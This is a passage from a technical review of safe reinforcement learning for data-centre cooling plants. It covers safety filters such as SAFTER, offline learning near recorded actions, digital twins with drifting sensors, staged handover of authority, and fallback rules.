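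The shield added 5% to 45% to the running time and ran its full check at 7% to 29% of steps. It usually predicted only one or two steps ahead, which would be too short for a chiller that must stay off for two hours. The function encoder needed 1,000 recorded episodes before policy training began. A plant whose records all come from one summer couldn't supply data varied enough to train the model to recognize fouling.

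### Keeping a way back

Before a four-legged robot carries out a command, SAFTER, a filter from Cinun and Hu, predicts the path the robot would take if it then began braking. That path must stay clear of obstacles at 20 moments over the next four seconds and end in a state where the robot can remain safe. With 120 laser measurements of the surroundings, the filter has 2,400 future distances to check.

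The filter combines all the safety margins $c_1,\dots,c_n$ into one number with a smooth minimum:

$$-\frac1\kappa\log\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\kappa c_i}.$$

This number is never larger than the smallest margin, so if it is positive, every margin is positive. Using a single number also gives the filter a single linear constraint, so it can find the nearest allowed command with a formula like the safety layer's. The safety layer could correct only one active limit at a time. SAFTER avoids this problem but is slightly more conservative.

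On unfamiliar simulated maps, the robot reached its goal in 98.8% of runs under a small change in layout, 88.6% under a medium one and 61.4% under a large one. With the same learning algorithm but without a filter, it reached the goal in 34.2%, 20.8% and 17.4% of runs. On two real courses, the robot succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts on one and 23 of 30 on the other.

All the failed SAFTER runs in simulation ended with the robot hitting an obstacle, touching a wall or falling, and none ran out of time. The filter has a safety theorem, but 38.6% of runs on the hardest map still failed. The theorem assumes continuous control, while the actual filter updates ten times a second. It also assumes that the laser can detect the obstacles, and it uses a simplified model of the robot. It doesn't cover sensor noise or a robot that fails to follow commands exactly.

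Much of SAFTER's benefit came from training the policy with updates that accounted for how the filter would alter each command. When Cinun and Hu replaced this part of the gradient with a cruder approximation and left the filter unchanged, success on the hardest map fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. Adding a good filter to a finished policy may therefore achieve less than training the two together.

A cooling plant could use 6 °C water as its braking manoeuvre. Before accepting a 10 °C setpoint, the controller would forecast the effect of using 10 °C for one step and then 6 °C for the next two hours. It would accept 10 °C only if the forecast inlet air temperature stayed at or below 27 °C throughout. This needs a model of the plant at its coldest setpoint, where operators often know its behaviour better than at a setpoint nobody has tried. SAFTER's tests changed the obstacles but not the robot's dynamics,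 so they don't show what would happen if the robot's brakes weakened or, in a cooling plant, if the coil fouled.

### Staying near the records

Because a critic is least reliable for actions missing from its data, one common method of offline reinforcement learning charges the policy for moving away from the recorded action:

$$\max_a\ Q(s,a)-w\,(a-a_{\text{rec}})^2.$$

Suppose the old controller always used 7 °C water on hot afternoons, and let $Q$ be minus the power in kilowatts. With $w=0$, the agent picks 10 °C, the setpoint that uses the least power. With $w=1.5$ it picks 9 °C, with $w=3$ it picks 8 °C, and with $w=8$ it stays at 7 °C. A larger weight makes unexpected results less likely but saves less power.

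This protects against unfamiliar actions but does little when the plant changes, because a setpoint that was safe in the records can become unsafe. If fouling adds 1.5 °C to every peak, the inlet air peaks at 27.1 °C with 8 °C water, no matter how often the old controller used that setpoint safely.

The best evidence for offline learning in cooling comes from Zhan and colleagues (ICLR 2025), whose agent controls the air-cooling units in the server rooms of a production data centre. Its model of the room must be consistent whether it runs forwards or backwards in time, a physical symmetry that helps it generalise from limited data. The temperature limit is a soft constraint because it enters training as a penalty in the reward. The agent ran for 2,000 hours without a reported violation, but there is no proof that it will always stay within the limit.

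Zero breaches in 2,000 hours is a good record, but it leaves room for rare breaches. If the hours were independent, we could be 95% confident only that the breach rate is below about 0.15% per hour, or 13 hours a year. But neighbouring hours share the same weather and much the same load. If each day counts as one observation, 2,000 hours are about 83 days, and the same calculation allows breaches on up to 3.6% of days, or 13 days a year. The energy savings are easier to establish because every hour gives information about energy use, while direct information about breaches comes only when one occurs.

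### Simulators, digital twins and new limits

Meta instead trained an agent in a physical simulation of a data centre building, then used it in one of its regions to choose how much air to supply to the servers. A simulator can include weather that the building has never experienced, and the agent's mistakes there do no harm. Meta's 2024 engineering post, *Simulator-Based Reinforcement Learning for Data Center Cooling Optimization*, reports average reductions of 20% in supply-fan energy and 4% in water use. Fan power rises so steeply with airflow that cutting the flow by about 7% saves about 20% of the power. The reported 20% covers only the supply fans, so it isn't comparable with Zhan and colleagues' savings on the whole cooling system.

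Training in a simulator helps only with changes that the simulator includes. A digital twin is a simulator that is adjusted to fit new sensor readings so that it can follow changes in the plant. If the twin predicts 26.4 °C but the sensor keeps reading 27.2 °C, a calibration routine can lower the coil's assumed capacity until the prediction matches the reading.

Recalibrating the twin could also be a mistake, because a clean coil and a sensor that reads 0.8 °C too high would produce the same data. A sensor that slowly drifts low is more dangerous. Each recalibration fits the twin to the false reading, so the room gets warmer while the predictions still match the recorded temperatures. The twin therefore needs an independent check, such as a second sensor or a heat balance.

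A changed limit is easier to handle because a filter on predicted temperatures and Li and colleagues' policy generator both take the limit as an input.

These remedies have reached very different stages:

| Remedy | Where it has run |
|---|---|
| Forecasting shield of Kwon and colleagues | Simulated patients |
| Adaptive shield for hidden parameters | Simulated robots |
| SAFTER | Simulation and 60 attempts by a real robot |
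| Policies regenerated for new limits | A simulated data centre |
| Offline learning of Zhan and colleagues | A production data centre, 2,000 hours |
| Meta's simulator-trained agent | A pilot in a working data centre region |
| BCOOLER's filter and fallback | Two commercial cooling plants, about three months each |

None of these studies has yet used a shield designed for changed conditions to control a cooling plant. The systems that did control cooling plants relied on simpler protections, and the studies did not deliberately test them with fouling, faulty sensors or extreme heat.

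### Handing over control in stages

In shadow operation, the agent receives live readings and chooses setpoints, but the old controller still runs the plant. Engineers can see how often the agent finds no acceptable setpoint, how often readings leave the range of its training data, and whether its forecasts are right for the setpoints the old controller uses.

In shadow operation, the agent proposes setpoints while the old controller stays in charge, so the effects of the agent's own choices are never observed. If the old controller uses 7 °C water and the agent proposes 9 °C, nobody finds out how the room would have responded to 9 °C. A month of shadow operation can therefore reveal unfamiliar weather but miss the more important problem, which is a bad forecast for an unfamiliar action.

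Staged authority fills that gap gradually. The server room's agent might first choose only between 7 and 8 °C, then gain 9 °C after enough hours without a breach, and 10 °C later. Google expanded authority in a similar but broader way when it moved from advising operators to direct control. Permission should depend on the conditions in which the agent operated safely. A safe record with 9 °C water in April is weak evidence about August, so an operator could allow 9 °C water when the outdoor temperature is below 25 °C and still withhold it above 30 °C.

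After the handover, the operator needs a rule for taking control back. One simple rule watches the average of the last eight forecast errors. Suppose the errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. Their average then has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt8}\approx0.18\ °\mathrm{C}.$$

An alarm at 0.5 °C would go off by mistake in about 0.2% of two-hour blocks, or roughly once in five weeks. If fouling adds 0.8 °C to every peak, the alarm goes off in about 95% of blocks. Real errors are correlated, so a plant would need to average over a longer period or set the alarm level higher. The alarm should also react to errors in the other direction, which may mean that a sensor has begun to read low.

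BCOOLER fell back on the plant's old control rules, but engineers had tuned those for the plant's earlier condition. If the coil has since fouled, the rules may keep choosing a setpoint that is now too warm. In the server room, 6 °C water is the better fallback while engineers find out what has changed, because it holds the hot-afternoon peak at 24.8 °C even with 0.8 °C of fouling. Using it takes 21 kW more than using 9 °C water, or about 500 kWh over a full day.
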